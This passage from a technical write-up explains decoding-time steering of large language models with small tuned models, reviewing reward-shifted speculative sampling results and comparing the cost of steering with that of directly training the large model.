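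They differ slightly because the products in this example sum to 0.9625, and the new rule never divides by that sum. Li and colleagues present a proof that their method recovers the optimum of RLHF, but the proof assumes that the products sum to one. The proof also considers only a single token, so the method still relies on the approximation used in token-by-token decoding. In practice, they found it better to raise p_S+ to a power below 0.5 when drawing replacements, which departs further from the theorem.

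The small models had 0.5 billion parameters for Llama 3 8B, 125 million for OPT-6.7B and 350 million for OPT-13B. They were trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and the supervised version was used as p_S. The test prompts came from Anthropic's dialogue data, and a separate 7B reward model scored the responses. Best-of-N drew ten responses for Llama 3 8B and five for the OPT models.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, reward | Seconds | OPT-6.7B, reward | Seconds | OPT-13B, reward | Seconds |
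|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 5.63 | 6.5 | 3.21 | 5.5 | 3.13 | 9.5 |
| Best-of-N | 6.37 | 58.0 | 3.28 | 22.7 | 3.49 | 69.4 |
| Ordinary speculative sampling | 5.74 | 7.6 | 2.00 | 3.1 | 3.85 | 14.9 |
| Reward-shifted sampling | 6.14 | 10.7 | 3.88 | 7.8 | 4.06 | 13.6 |

The paper reports that the method is 2.9 to 5.4 times faster than best-of-N, but it is 42% to 65% slower than running the large model alone. It ran the large model 86 to 115 times to generate up to 128 tokens, so most passes produced little more than one token.

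The reward scores may be unreliable. Ordinary speculative sampling reproduces the large model's distribution exactly, so its scores should match those of the large model alone. They differ by 1.21 for OPT-6.7B and 0.72 for OPT-13B, which is as large as most of the gains from reward-shifted sampling. The results come from a single run, and chance or a flaw in the code could explain much of the apparent gains. The paper also compares the steered Llama 3 8B with two versions that other people had trained with DPO and PPO. Beating these versions is weak evidence for the method because they scored 4.85 and 5.62, no better than the unsteered model.

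Other work also combines steering with drafting. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, sample from a mixture of a large and a small model's distributions to give the large one a safety property. They report that decoding is faster and the model stays helpful on harmless requests. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* takes drafts from a small model and scores them with a separate reward model, so it doesn't need a small aligned model.

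### Steering or training

Training the large model costs a great deal once, while steering costs a little more for every token. Which is cheaper depends on how many tokens the model will write. With a published small pair, steering has no training cost, and the break-even point is

tokens = cost of training the large model / extra cost of steering per token.

For Llama 2 70B, steering added 32 seconds to a 512-token response on five GPUs, or roughly 88 GPU-hours per million tokens. A busy service would need far less GPU time per token because it can process many requests in the same pass. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that this batching cuts GPU time per token by a factor of 100.

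| Cost of training, in GPU-hours | Break-even, one request at a time | Break-even, many requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 million tokens | 1.1 billion tokens |
| 37,000 | 420 million tokens | 42 billion tokens |
| 150,000 | 1.7 billion tokens | 170 billion tokens |

The second row uses the computing needed for supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 Think, and the third adds its longer reinforcement learning run. The figures show only the order of magnitude, because Olmo 3 Think is smaller than Llama 2 70B and was trained on different hardware. Someone who generates 25,000 tokens a day would take 46 years to reach 420 million tokens, so they would do better to steer the model than to train it. Training is the better choice for a service that generates 500 million tokens a day, since it would reach 42 billion in 12 weeks.

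Several things move the break-even point. Drafting reduces the extra computation per token, perhaps by a lot. Having to train the small model first reduces the compute that steering saves. Fine-tuning for a single narrow task can take little compute. The arithmetic training set that Liu and colleagues used has only 7,473 examples, though they still needed a 256-chip TPU to tune the 70B model on it. The calculation also assumes that steering and direct tuning give equally good results, but the directly tuned model is better on most benchmarks.

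Steering also lets a team compare training recipes before training a large model. A new pair of small models can immediately steer any compatible large model. A team can therefore try ten recipes on a 7B model, use each result to steer a 70B model, and pay to train the 70B model only with the best recipe.
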